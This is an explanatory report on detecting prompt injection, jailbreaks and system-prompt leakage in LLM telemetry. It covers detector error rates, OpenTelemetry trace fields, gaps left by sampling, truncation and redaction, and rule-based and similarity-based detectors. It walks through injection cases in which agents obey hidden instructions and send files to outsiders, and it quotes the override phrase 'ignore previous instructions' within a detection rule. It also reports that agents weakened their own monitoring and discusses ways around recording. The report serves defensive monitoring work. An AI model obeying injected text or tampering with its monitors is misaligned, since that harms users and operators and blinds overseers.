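# Detecting prompt injection, jailbreaks and system-prompt leakage in telemetry: what monitors can and cannot catch

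## The three attacks and the monitor that looks for them

A large language model (LLM) continues text, and an application built on one assembles the text for it to continue. The text begins with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and is usually hidden from the user. The user's message follows, along with anything the application has fetched, such as an email, a database record or a web page. Many applications, called agents, also let the model's output trigger tools, such as a calendar search or a bank transfer, and add the tool output to the text for the next step. Many teams record this traffic and scan it for three kinds of abuse: prompt injection, jailbreaks and leakage of the system prompt.

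Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator or user did not give. In the direct form, the user types text that overrides the operator's instructions. For example, if a cooking site tells its assistant to discuss only food, a visitor might type that this rule has lapsed, ask for a limerick about football, and get one. In the indirect form, the text is in material that the application reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs against a job description. Without accessing the recruiter's system, one candidate adds a line to their CV, hidden from the recruiter, that tells the model to approve the CV for interview.

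A jailbreak is an input meant to make a model break its own safety rules. In one familiar kind, role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character who has no rules, hoping it will answer a question it would otherwise refuse. The football limerick is an injection but not a jailbreak, since no safety rule forbids limericks.

System-prompt leakage occurs when a model reveals its system prompt in its answers, whether word for word, in paraphrase or piece by piece. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, an entry in a list of risks kept by the software-security non-profit OWASP, gives the example of a bank's chatbot whose system prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 a day. A customer who gets the chatbot to recite its instructions learns the limit and anything else the operator wrote there.

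These attacks differ largely in who can write the offending text, which determines where a monitor has to look. The US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes attackers who can only send queries to the model from those who can alter a resource that the model will later read.

| Attack | Who writes the text | Who usually bears the harm | Where an attempt shows | Where success shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
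| Direct injection | The user | The operator | User's input | Answer or action |
| Indirect injection | An outsider who can edit a document, web page or record | The user or the operator | Tool output or fetched document | Action or answer |
| Jailbreak | The user | Third parties whom the output could hurt; the operator | User's input | Answer |
| System-prompt leakage | Usually the user | The operator | User's input, sometimes only over several turns | Answer |

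The terms are less settled than the table suggests. NIST defines a jailbreak as one kind of direct prompting attack. Gakh and Bahsi (2025), in *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, classify system-prompt theft as a type of prompt injection. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, separate the attacks by objective. They add that injection or jailbreak techniques can help an attacker extract a system prompt, but that success at one objective does not establish success at another. Two products that both report "prompt injections" may therefore be counting different things, and their totals are hard to compare without knowing each vendor's definition.

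### One stream of text

Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection. An attacker types a database command into a field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the user's text to the database separately from the command, so the database never interprets the text as a command.

A language model has no equivalent. The application joins the system prompt, the user's message and the fetched document into one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and the model predicts the token most likely to come next. David C writes that the model makes no distinction between data and instructions. Gakh and Bahsi add two reasons why it is hard to separate them afterwards. Both share the syntax of ordinary human language, and developers train models to follow instructions, which models tend to do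 wherever the instructions appear in the prompt.

Developers can mark the untrusted parts of a prompt, or train a model to give the operator's instructions priority. David C accepts that such measures make injection harder, but he doubts that any of them will eliminate it the way parameterised queries eliminated SQL injection, because they all impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. He includes detectors among these measures. A detector is any rule, classifier or model that labels or scores text as an attack. It has to guess, from the wording or from what the model does next, whether the model should follow a sentence that looks like an instruction. An email saying "please send me the report by Friday" also contains an instruction, usually a legitimate one.

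### What the monitor reads, and when

Telemetry is the data a running system emits about its own behaviour. The *Observability primer* from OpenTelemetry, a project that supplies widely used telemetry tools, defines a trace as the record of the path a single request takes through a system. A trace consists of spans, each recording the name and timing of one unit of work. In the recruiter's case, the top span would cover the whole request to assess a candidate. The spans beneath it would cover fetching the CV, the model call that scored it, and perhaps the tool call that booked an interview. The team's recording setup determines whether those spans also hold the text of the CV and of the model's answer. David C advises logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output as well as its tool use. He notes that an attacker will probably need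 several tries to get an attack right, so failed tool calls may be an early sign of one.

A monitor can check this material inline, before the next step runs, or after the fact, using the recorded trace. An inline check can stop that step.

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, studies a common inline setup in which a small detector screens every tool output before the agent reads it. If the detector flags an output, the application either drops it or halts the task and asks a human, so a false alarm can disrupt a legitimate task. In one of Liu's examples, a user asks an agent to change a password and pay a bill. The password tool returns a single line confirming the update, and PIGuard, an openly available classifier from 2025, gives that line an attack score of 1.00, the highest possible. An application that drops flagged outputs would fail this task even though nothing malicious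 had happened. An inline check also delays every request, though the delay can be small. AdvGuard, the screen for extraction attempts that Nayan and colleagues built, took about 33 milliseconds per query on average.

Checks that run after the fact can't stop an attack, but they have more evidence to work with. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) describes a detector that reads a finished log. For each step, the log records the tool used, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments passed to the tool and what came back. The detector also receives the user's list of contacts, because whether forwarding a document is routine or theft can depend on whether the user knows the recipient, and the text of the step alone does not settle that. The detector marks the step where an attack entered and the steps it corrupted, which helps an operator decide what to undo and which source to distrust.

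The timing of a check also limits what it can detect. A check that screens a tool output runs before the model has reacted to it, so even an accurate one can detect only that the output contains an injection, not whether the model obeyed it. An inline check can also run later, after the model proposes an action but before the action is executed. MELON, one of the defences that Pinjari and Saint-Germain review, runs at this point and compares the agent's next action with and without the user's task. If the same action appears either way, it probably came from the tool output rather than the user. But such a check needs control of the running agent, which a team that only receives logs does not have.

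### Counting the errors

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alert when it exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. The results fall into four cells. The invented counts below are for a detector that has screened 1,000 tool outputs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an attack | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 18 | 882 | 900 |

The detection rate, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of attacks that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags, 18 of 900, or 2%. Precision is the share of alerts that are real attacks, 80 of 98, or about 82%. Precision depends on both rows of the table, so it falls when attacks become rarer, even if the other two rates stay the same. Liu points out that a deployed detector receives harmless tool outputs far more often than injected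 ones.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) uses a method that is easy to copy. It scores a collection of harmless prompts and sets the threshold so that only the highest-scoring 1% would trigger an alert. The share of attacks missed at a 1% false-alarm rate varies enormously between detectors. At its default threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the harmless tool outputs that Liu drew from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. When Liu raised the threshold to hold false alarms at 1%, PIGuard caught 2.1% of the injected outputs. Other detectors in the same October 2026 test did far better, but PIGuard's results show why a detection rate is nearly useless without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

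### Attempt, compliance, harm, alert

The doctored CV can involve four separate events, which monitors and their dashboards often treat as one. There is an attempt when the file reaches the recruiter's system, compliance if the model scores the CV highly because of the hidden line, harm if a better candidate loses the interview as a result, and an alert if a monitor notifies the recruiter. The model may ignore the line, or it may obey and the recruiter may still reject the candidate after reading the CV. An alert may come in any of these cases or in none, and as the password confirmation shows, it may come when nobody attempted anything.

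Most detectors measure only whether an attack was attempted, and the way researchers test them makes this easy to miss. To build a test set, Liu replayed the benchmark's correct tool calls with attack text planted in the data, and labelled an output as injected if it differed from its clean counterpart. This method gives reliable labels, but no language model took part in the replay, so there was no agent to comply or refuse. A detection rate of 80% on such a set therefore means that the detector caught 80% of attempted attacks.

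The distinction between an attempted attack and a successful one matters because success rates vary widely. In InjecAgent, a benchmark from 2024, an agent running on GPT-4 followed the injected instructions in roughly a quarter of cases. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with 1,000 sampled trials, all of which contained an attack. Researchers measured how strongly the model's internal state represented the injected text as something the user had said. The attacks succeeded 2% of the time when that signal was weakest and 70% of the time when it was strongest.

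*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* also tests whether detectors that read a model's internal state can distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. It scores them by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless input, where 0.5 is chance. Two of the detectors, J-Lens and PIShield, are fitted to the presence of an injection or to concepts related to attacks. Against a Gemma model, J-Lens scored 0.788 on failed attacks but only 0.519 on successful ones, and PIShield also tended to do better on failed attacks. A plausible explanation is that a model that recognises an attack tends to resist it, so these detectors respond best to the attacks that matter least. Attention Tracker, which belongs to a group that did better on successful attacks, scored 0.949 on those against a Qwen model and 0.887 on those against Gemma. Internal signals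 of compliance therefore exist, but a team needs access to the model's internals to use them.

When compliance has to be inferred from behaviour, the result depends on what counts as compliance. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) compares two measures on AgentDojo. The benchmark's official check records a success only if the agent fully achieves the attacker's goal. The paper's own label records compliance if, after reading the injection, the agent makes a call that changes something and includes an identifier belonging to the attacker, such as an account number or email address. A transfer to the attacker's account with the wrong subject line fails the official check but counts as compliance under the paper's label. The paper's label is surely the right measure for anyone responsible for the money.

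Biswas faced a related problem when testing whether injections that detectors had missed would work. He asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, to summarise the documents, and looked for signs that they had obeyed the injections, such as an emoji or a reply in another language. Since models sometimes produce these unprompted, he also ran the documents without injections and subtracted the rate at which the signs still appeared. The three detectors he tested had missed most of the injections that worked.

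DriftNet has a separate label for an injection that the agent read but did not follow, whereas earlier detectors of its kind left such cases out or counted them as safe. On its September 2026 test set, it raised no alarm on any of 218 resisted attacks, and its overall F1, a score that combines precision and detection rate, was 0.983. Pinjari and Saint-Germain acknowledge that the data are synthetic and come from a single generator, and that a simple lookup of names and addresses classifies 86% of the cases correctly, so real logs will probably be harder. Raising no alarm on resisted attacks may suit someone investigating a compromise, who may want only the attacks that worked, but a team that wants to know who is probing its system needs to see the failed attacks too.

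Whether a monitor can tell an attempted leak from a successful one depends on whether it sees the model's answers. AdvGuard monitors only users' queries, so, as Nayan and colleagues say, it detects behaviour associated with extraction but cannot determine whether a leak has occurred. Even a confirmed leak may be harmless. OWASP argues that operators should not treat the system prompt as a secret, and that the danger lies in putting sensitive information such as passwords in it, or in relying on it to enforce permissions that other software should enforce. The 2026 edition of OWASP's top 10 for LLM applications has no entry called system prompt leakage. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists "hidden context exposure" in its place.

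Harm is the least documented event. Practitioners put prompt injection at the top of OWASP's August 2026 list, but it would not have made the top ten on recorded incidents alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP says fewer clean exploits reach a public database because teams work hard to stop injection. That may be right, but recorded incidents would also be few if most attempts failed, or if many succeeded and nobody noticed. Counting attempts cannot distinguish between these explanations.

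## What a trace records and what it leaves out

Suppose a user asks an assistant to go through their email and deal with anything urgent. One message, from a stranger, contains an instruction to send the latest supplier contract to a given address. The assistant treats the instruction as part of its job and calls a tool that sends the contract. Anyone investigating afterwards depends on the trace, and whether it contains the stranger's instruction depends mostly on settings chosen before the email arrived.

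### One email in six spans

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual shape of such a recording. A top-level span called `invoke_agent` covers the whole request. Beneath it sit a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call. With content recording switched on, the email request would produce roughly this:

| Span | What goes in | What comes out | Stranger's text |
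|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | The user's request | The final answer | Depends on the recording setup |
| `chat`, first call | System prompt, user's request | A request to read the inbox | Absent |
| `execute_tool read_inbox` | Search terms | The morning's emails | In the tool result |
| `chat`, second call | The same, plus the emails | A request to send the contract | In the input messages |
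| `execute_tool send_email` | Address and attachment | A confirmation | Only his address, in the arguments |
| `chat`, third call | Everything so far | An answer to the user | In the input messages again |

The field names come from OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. In a `chat` span, `gen_ai.input.messages` holds the conversation sent to the model, in order, and `gen_ai.output.messages` holds the reply. The system prompt goes in `gen_ai.system_instructions` if the model provider accepts it separately, and otherwise among the input messages. A tool span has `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` and `gen_ai.tool.call.result`. Every input message has a role. The emails have the role "tool" and include the identifier of the call that fetched them.

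The stranger's text is therefore in three places, each of which gives a detector different information. The tool result contains the emails without the system prompt or the user's request. The input messages contain all of them together, and the detector has to separate them by role because the surrounding format can shift a classifier's score. The same email also appears in the input to every later model call, so one attack may raise several alerts unless the monitor matches them by call identifier. The arguments of `send_email` contain the stranger's address in an action the assistant took, which is evidence of compliance and not just of an attempt.

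### What the conventions leave off by default

OpenTelemetry's working group on generative AI started in April 2024 with model names, token counts and response times, according to Greptime (2026). Version 1.37 of the conventions replaced the separate event for each message with the three message fields described above. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved the conventions to their own repository in June 2026, and that as of August 21 they still had the status "Development" and no official release.

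OpenTelemetry asks recording libraries built for version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old format unless a user opts in to the new one. A detector that looks only for `gen_ai.input.messages` can therefore find nothing in those traces, and someone monitoring them could mistake the missing data for an absence of attacks.

Even in the new format, message fields, system instructions, and tool-call arguments and results are opt-in. OpenTelemetry tells library developers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive and often large. By default, VS Code Copilot, the coding assistant in the project's walkthrough, exports metadata such as model names, token counts and durations, but no prompts or tool arguments.

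A default trace of the email attack would show that the assistant used the inbox tool and then the send tool, and how long each took, but not the email, the address or the contract. A detector that looks for injected wording would have no text to score, although the order of the spans may still hint at an attack. Failed tool calls, a possible early sign of an attack, do leave an error type in the default record.

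A team that wants the text can put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and leave a reference on the spans. OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for production systems with large volumes or sensitive data, since it allows stricter access controls. Its conventions do not yet define a common format for the reference, so the detector needs custom code to follow it.

The trace can also include the detector's own verdict. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines an event, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`, with fields for the name of the test, a score, a label such as "pass" or "fail", and an explanation. Where possible, the event attaches to the span it evaluates. As Wang points out, OpenTelemetry provides a format for recording the result but does not run the evaluation. The event is a little awkward for injection because it is meant for evaluations of a model's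 output, while a scan of the inbox checks text that is about to become the model's input. Microsoft's own OpenTelemetry package is a closer match. It gives each security check a separate span, placed under the model call or tool call that the check protects. An investigator can then see which checks ran on `read_inbox` and the result of each.

### Inside the application, at a gateway, or under both

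Collecting telemetry inside the application gives the fullest view of the conversation. *AgentTrace* (AlSayyad, Huang and Pal, 2026) describes a Python package that replaces each public method of an agent with a wrapper. The wrapper logs the start of the call, runs the original method, and logs the result or the error. The package also records prompts, completions and any reasoning that the model returns in a marked segment, and it uses OpenTelemetry's ready-made patches to log web requests and database queries. Its method records contain only summaries of arguments and results, so a detector looking for an attacker's exact words would need the prompt log. The paper describes the overhead as low but reports no measurements of overhead or detection.

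But an application can only log what passes through its own code. If the assistant ran a script that sent the contract, the application might record that the "run script" call succeeded but not what the script did. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to bypass application-level monitoring tools.

A gateway is a separate service through which an agent's calls must pass. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, propose one that records under whose authority each tool call ran. It labels each call as read, write, share or invoke, and can add whether the data went outside the organisation and how sensitive it was. By design, it doesn't inspect prompts or the content of calls. For the email attack, it would record that the assistant read a mailbox and then shared a contract externally, both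 on the user's authority. The record would not show that the instructions came from a stranger, and Mishra and Sharad state that an injected action still counts as the user's delegated action.

Their gateway adds attribution. Suppose the assistant is also carrying out a standing order to send suppliers their contracts. Ordinary traces record which step caused which, but not which of the two assignments authorised the email. Mishra and Sharad prove that no analysis of such traces can recover this in general, because two different allocations of steps to assignments can produce identical records. Their worked example doesn't quite work, because the two allocations it compares are the same, but the proof requires only that the trace have no field for the assignment. Investigators who want to know everything a compromised task touched therefore need a record, made at the time, of which assignment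 authorised each step.

Other gateways sit between the application and the model provider. The full prompt passes through them, so they could record the stranger's text. TrueFoundry, which published Wang's article, sells a gateway of this kind. Neither kind can monitor a tool that the application runs locally without going through the gateway.

AgentSight collects data using eBPF, which runs small, verified programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. One program attaches to the encryption library and copies the agent's traffic with the model in readable form. Another logs the processes the agent starts, the files it opens and the network connections it makes. AgentSight then links the two streams by tracing each process back to the agent that started it, looking for actions within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and matching file names, addresses or commands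 in the response to those in the action. A second language model reads the combined trace and judges whether the behaviour fits the task.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a coding agent asked to download and build a program. The program's documentation led the agent to a web page with a hidden instruction, and the agent sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model gave the trace a high attack score. In separate tests with Claude Code on three programming tasks, recording added 2.9% to the running time on average and 4.9% at worst. The evidence for detection comes from one staged attack, and the paper reports no false-alarm rate. An agent that installs software all day would produce many harmless traces that look odd to an outside reader.

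Operating-system collection suits coding agents best, since much of their work is starting processes and changing files. The email assistant may do nothing locally except exchange encrypted messages with a model provider and a mail service. AgentSight could still read the model traffic, including the stranger's email, but the kernel log would add little beyond a connection to the mail service. Operating-system collection also requires control of the machine, and a company that rents a hosted assistant does not have that control.

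### How the text gets lost on the way

Switching content capture on gets the text into the pipeline, but the pipeline may still drop or alter it before a detector reads it.

Many systems limit cost by sampling, which keeps only a fraction of traces. OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK* keeps everything by default, but operators can set a ratio. The sampler usually decides whether to keep a span just before it begins, when only the span's name and a few initial attributes, such as the model requested, are available. It cannot select requests that involve suspicious emails, because the assistant has not fetched those emails yet. Dropping a span loses all its data and normally drops the spans beneath it too.

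If a team keeps a random 10% of traces and its detector catches 80% of the attacks in them, it will catch 8% of all attacks. An attacker who makes ten separate attempts has about a 65% chance of leaving at least one in the record, so sampling hurts detection of a single successful attack more than detection of a persistent attacker. OpenTelemetry's AlwaysRecord setting, usually used to produce accurate statistics, could remedy this. It exports only the sample but passes every span to processing code inside the application, where a detector could read all the traffic.

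**Truncation.** OpenTelemetry's *Common specification concepts* sets no default limit on the length of a text value, but operators can add one, and the service that stores the traces may have its own. New Relic, a commercial monitoring service, cuts off text at a documented limit of 4,095 characters, which a morning's worth of email could easily exceed.

Where the text is cut depends on the format. If the recording library stores the messages as structured data, the limit applies to each value separately, so a long email loses only its own ending. Some libraries can't yet do this on spans, so they flatten the whole conversation into a single string. The limit then applies to that string, and since messages are in chronological order, the newest are lost first. In the example's second model call, the newest message is the tool output containing the stranger's email. OpenTelemetry's rules make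 a log warning about the cut optional, although New Relic creates an error record when it alters a value. Teams can avoid the problem by storing the full text separately, or they can at least mark shortened values so that the detector doesn't report them as clean.

**Redaction.** *OpenTelemetry GenAI in the wild* (Groves, 2026) counts it as an advantage that a company's existing sampling and redaction rules apply automatically to the new spans, but this can hinder detection. A rule that replaces every email address with the same placeholder would hide the stranger's address both in his email and in the arguments of `send_email`. The detector could no longer match the two, or check whether the user knows the recipient, as DriftNet does with its list of contacts. Replacing each address with its own consistent pseudonym would preserve the match while keeping the address out of the trace. The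 contact list would need to use the same pseudonyms.

An email is easier for a detector to assess if the trace records where it came from. NVIDIA's guardrails software can write an older event format that silently skips any message whose role is not on a fixed list. The role "function" is not on that list, so if an application gives its tool outputs that role, the trace omits them. Nonstandard field names cause similar trouble. A user complained in *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support* that Vercel's AI development kit stored prompts under its own field names, so outside tools needed an adapter to extract them. Vercel's *@ai-sdk/otel@1.0.0* has since added the standard names.

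Even when correct, the role "tool" and the call identifier show only that a text came from the inbox, not whether a colleague or a stranger wrote it, so the detector has to find the sender in the result itself. The conversation identifier is the important label for system-prompt leaks that unfold over several turns, because it links one request to the next. OpenTelemetry requires it only when it is available, and an application that manages its own conversation history may have to add it by hand.

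**Uninstrumented tools.** Applications often run tools from their own code. Automatic recording may not cover these calls, and OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the spans themselves. If `read_inbox` has no span, the email still appears in the input of the next model call. If `send_email` has no span, the model's output still contains the request to send the contract, but nothing confirms that the email was sent. Even when a document search has a span, it lists the retrieved documents only if the team opts in. Each entry should then have at least an identifier and a relevance score but need not include the text, so a detector may have to look for the text in the next model call.

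**Images and audio.** If the stranger had put his instruction in an attached picture, the trace might hold an encoded image or a reference to a file, and a text detector couldn't find the instruction in either. The team would have to extract the words from the picture, or transcribe a recording, before the scan. It would also have to keep the original file, because a reference is useless once the storage service has deleted the file.

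### A span arrives when its step is over

A recording library normally exports a span after the step has ended, because it doesn't have the result and the duration until then. OpenTelemetry's Ruby documentation describes a hook that runs when a span ends and should not block the application. OpenTelemetry's *Class BatchSpanProcessor* describes a common next stage, which collects finished spans into batches and passes them to an exporter.

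By the time a detector reads the `send_email` span, the assistant has already sent the contract. The `read_inbox` span ends earlier, and a fast detector might flag it while the model is still processing the emails. But the export process doesn't make the assistant wait for a verdict, and batching uses up some of the available time. A detector that needs the complete trace has to wait for `invoke_agent` to end, which happens last. Stopping a step requires an inline check in the application or at a gateway, and what the check can prevent depends on where it is placed. Exported spans can still help limit the damage, for example by prompting someone to suspend the assistant's access to the mailbox before the next request.

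### The price of a complete record

A trace complete enough for a detector also stores sensitive text. In the example, it contains every email that arrived that morning, including those unrelated to the attack. It may also contain the system prompt at each model call, in which case anyone with access to the trace can read the prompt without tricking the model into revealing it.

Traces take up more space than the conversations they record because each model call stores the message history again. If an agent makes 20 model calls and each adds an email's worth of text to the history, the recorded inputs total 210 emails' worth (1 + 2 + 3, and so on up to 20). Storing each message once and referring to it afterwards avoids most of this repetition, but requires extra engineering.

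Wang advises teams to write a policy, before they turn on content capture, on which environments may record full text, what to filter, where the data may go, how long to keep it and who may retrieve it. Retention also affects detection, because a team that deletes the text after a week can't rescan older traffic when it learns of a new kind of attack. Naik, Saroj and colleagues (2026), in *Traccia*, propose storing a cryptographic hash with each record, which changes if anyone alters the content. The hash can help show that a surviving record is genuine, but it doesn't replace the text because a detector can't scan it for attacks.

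### Recording out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit files or settings on the machine it runs on may also be able to change what gets recorded about it. It might do so because an injected instruction leads it to, or because it treats the recorder as an obstacle to its task. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring.

Recording inside the application is the most exposed to this. AgentTrace's wrappers run in the same process as the agent, and the package writes some of its logs to local files. AlSayyad and colleagues also designed it so that a recording failure never stops the agent. That is sensible for a debugging tool, since few users want a full disk to stop their assistant, but it lets the agent keep running unobserved. For risky actions, a security team might reasonably choose the opposite and block the agent from, for example,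 sending an email that cannot be logged.

Zheng and colleagues argue that monitoring at the kernel and network boundaries no longer depends on the agent's cooperation, and they call these boundaries tamper-proof. That claim is too strong for AgentSight as built, because part of it runs as an ordinary background program on the same machine, and that program is safe only if the agent lacks the rights to stop it. A gateway on another machine, with its own credentials and with storage the agent can't write to, is better protected, but it records only the calls that pass through it.

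A team can also check one collector's records against another's. Mishra and Sharad warn that when a record lacks a label for delegated authority, an investigator can't tell whether there was no delegation or the recording failed. Similarly, a missing span could mean that the action never happened or that it wasn't recorded. If the mail gateway logged a sent contract but the application's trace has no matching `send_email` span, the team has a reason to investigate even if no detector flagged the email.

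## Keyword rules and similarity to known attacks

The simplest test a monitor can run on the text of an email or prompt is to compare it with known attacks. A rule engine compares the wording, while a similarity search compares something closer to the meaning. Munirathinam (2026), in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, reviewed widely used open-source detectors and found that all of them relied on some mix of handwritten rules, similarity search and trained classifiers. Rules and similarity search take very little code. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026), for example, describes a detector made of ten rules and eight example sentences.

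### The override phrase and the manual that quotes it

A rule may be a plain keyword, but most are regular expressions, which are patterns that each match a set of similar strings. One of those ten rules matches "ignore", followed by "previous", "all" or "prior", and then "instructions", "labels" or "classifications", in upper or lower case. The engine checks the text against each pattern, and in the simplest design a single match raises an alert.

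If the stranger's email asking for the supplier contract began with "ignore previous instructions", the rule would match it. The rule would also match a chapter from a security manual in the same inbox that says "Attackers often tell the assistant to 'ignore previous instructions'", because the pattern checks for those three words and not for whether the writer is giving an order or describing one. *The Mirror Design Pattern* (Corll, 2026) calls this the problem of use versus mention, and counts it among the errors that remain even in a trained classifier with a high detection rate.

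For *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) wrote rules before testing to match override phrases, requests for the system prompt, role-play and encoded text, and counted any match as an attack. On the benchmark's ordinary test set, published in September 2026, every alert was correct (a precision of 1.0), but the rules caught only 3.5% of the 2,070 attacks, or about 72. The same rules also flagged 337 (22.9%) of 1,472 harmless prompts about security, system prompts and related subjects.

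The perfect precision therefore depends heavily on the harmless prompts in the ordinary test set, which are mostly general questions and instructions. If the rules had screened both sets together, the roughly 72 correct alerts would have been mixed with 337 false ones, for a precision of about 18%. Shire and Kim warn that they assembled the security-related prompts to provoke false alarms, so 22.9% is not an estimate of the false-alarm rate in everyday traffic. Such prompts would be rare on a cooking site but might be common for an assistant used by a company's security staff.

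They also meant their rule set as a lower bound, and a bigger one does catch more. Corll tested a set of 75 handwritten patterns, which still caught only 14.1% of attacks, with a precision of 99.2%.

### Comparing meanings

A similarity search starts with an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings usually get vectors that point in similar directions. The search compares the new text's vector, a, with the vector b of each stored attack:

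cosine similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of the vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Vectors that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. The detector takes the highest similarity to any stored attack and raises an alert if it is above the threshold. Some tools report cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, and raise an alert when it is below a threshold.

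In June 2025, Gakh and Bahsi tested rules and similarity searches on the same attacks. They built a document assistant on GPT-3.5 and wrote 11 classes of requests for its system prompt. Some asked plainly, some included an override phrase, some respelled words, and others combined several techniques. For each class they kept 1,000 requests that had leaked the prompt, so all 11,000 attacks, unlike Liu's planted injections, had worked on a model. They added 1,000 harmless prompts and ran both sets through three open-source packages. LLM Guard relies on a trained classifier, while Vigil and Rebuff each combine several scanners, including rules and a similarity search.

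Vigil's rules caught 24.8% of the attacks and Rebuff's caught 33%. Both rule sets mainly target override phrases, and only three of the 11 attack classes contained one in ordinary spelling, so Gakh and Bahsi expected about 27.3% at best. Vigil fell short because its rules lacked one synonym. Rebuff's list lacked the same word, but its looser matching also caught some respelled phrases. Rebuff raised no false alarms, though the harmless prompts were ordinary requests to a document assistant and included no extracts from security manuals.

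The similarity searches did much better. Gakh and Bahsi loaded both with the same two public collections of known attacks, and Vigil's search caught 85.9% of the leak attempts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Rebuff's caught 87.5% at 0.7%. The results varied a good deal by class:

| Leak attempt | Vigil | Rebuff | Rebuff with respelled attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 85.9% | 91.4% | 92.7% |
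| Request with an override phrase | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Respelled request | 55.9% | 71.8% | 99.7% |
| Request padded with repeated characters | 62.5% | 71.2% | 75.9% |

The second row is perfect because the stored collections consisted of override phrases and role-play attacks. Respelling, which replaced letters with similar-looking digits and symbols, made the requests less similar to anything in the store. When Gakh and Bahsi added respelled examples, Rebuff caught nearly all respelled requests, but detection of padded requests barely improved. They conclude that a similarity search mainly detects the kinds of attack already in its store.

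These figures probably overstate performance, because Gakh and Bahsi chose the thresholds using the same prompts on which they report the results. At the default thresholds, both searches raised many false alarms. They also tested another similarity check in Vigil, which compares a user's prompt with the model's answer on the theory that an attack produces an answer unlike the request. Harmless prompts had scores across the whole range, so no threshold worked.

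There is also little reason to expect vectors to separate the email from the manual, since the two share a subject and several exact words. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained a simple classifier on such vectors and tested it with NotInject, a set of 339 harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the classifier caught 1.4% of the injections. It used the same kind of information as a nearest-match search, though it is not one itself.

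Keyword monitors usually clean up respelled text before matching it. *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* (2026) describes a rule layer that converts variant characters to a standard form, collapses extra spaces and decodes common encodings. This lets the rules match disguised copies of a known phrase, but it can't help with an attack that uses different words.

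### What bigger rule packs add

Munirathinam maintains prompt-shield, an open-source package with a much larger set of rules. The paper appeared in April 2026, and its July revision reports how the rules did on several public collections of attacks, with the package's trained classifier switched off:

| Collection | Attacks caught | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject (sample) | 978 of 1,000 | 97.8% |
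| InjecAgent | 1,796 of 2,108 | 85.2% |
| Open-Prompt-Injection | 128 of 200 | 64.0% |
| Garak (two groups of tests) | 3,294 of 5,968 | 55.2% |
| AgentDojo | 17 of 35 | 48.6% |
| deepset | 1 of 60 | 1.7% |

Similar rules can thus look excellent or useless depending on the test. LLMail-Inject consists largely of direct override phrases, while most attacks in the deepset collection are paraphrased. The rules caught 63% of the 8,276 attacks in InjecAgent, Open-Prompt-Injection and Garak combined. They caught about 92% of explicit overrides and about 99% of attempts to extract data, which often contain something distinctive such as a web address or an account number. They caught only about 37% of subtle indirect injections, which read like ordinary requests, and this rate matters most for an assistant that reads other people's email.

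To catch paraphrases, Munirathinam borrowed a method that biologists use to find related stretches of DNA or protein. The detector aligns the words of a new text with 187 stored attack sequences. An identical word adds three points, a synonym from the same group adds two, and an unrelated or extra word subtracts one, so a text can match a stored attack even after some words are changed or inserted. On the deepset collection, this raised the number of attacks caught from 1 to 14 of 60, with no false alarms on 56 harmless prompts. But on NotInject, it raised the false-alarm rate from 0.9% to 3.8%. Munirathinam attributes the increase to broad synonym groups, which make a request to see the instructions for a chemistry demonstration resemble a request for the system prompt.

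The synonym groups are public, so an attacker can choose words outside them. In a small test of this weakness, detection fell from 19 of 20 attacks to none. Munirathinam proposes running the method alongside detectors that use other evidence.

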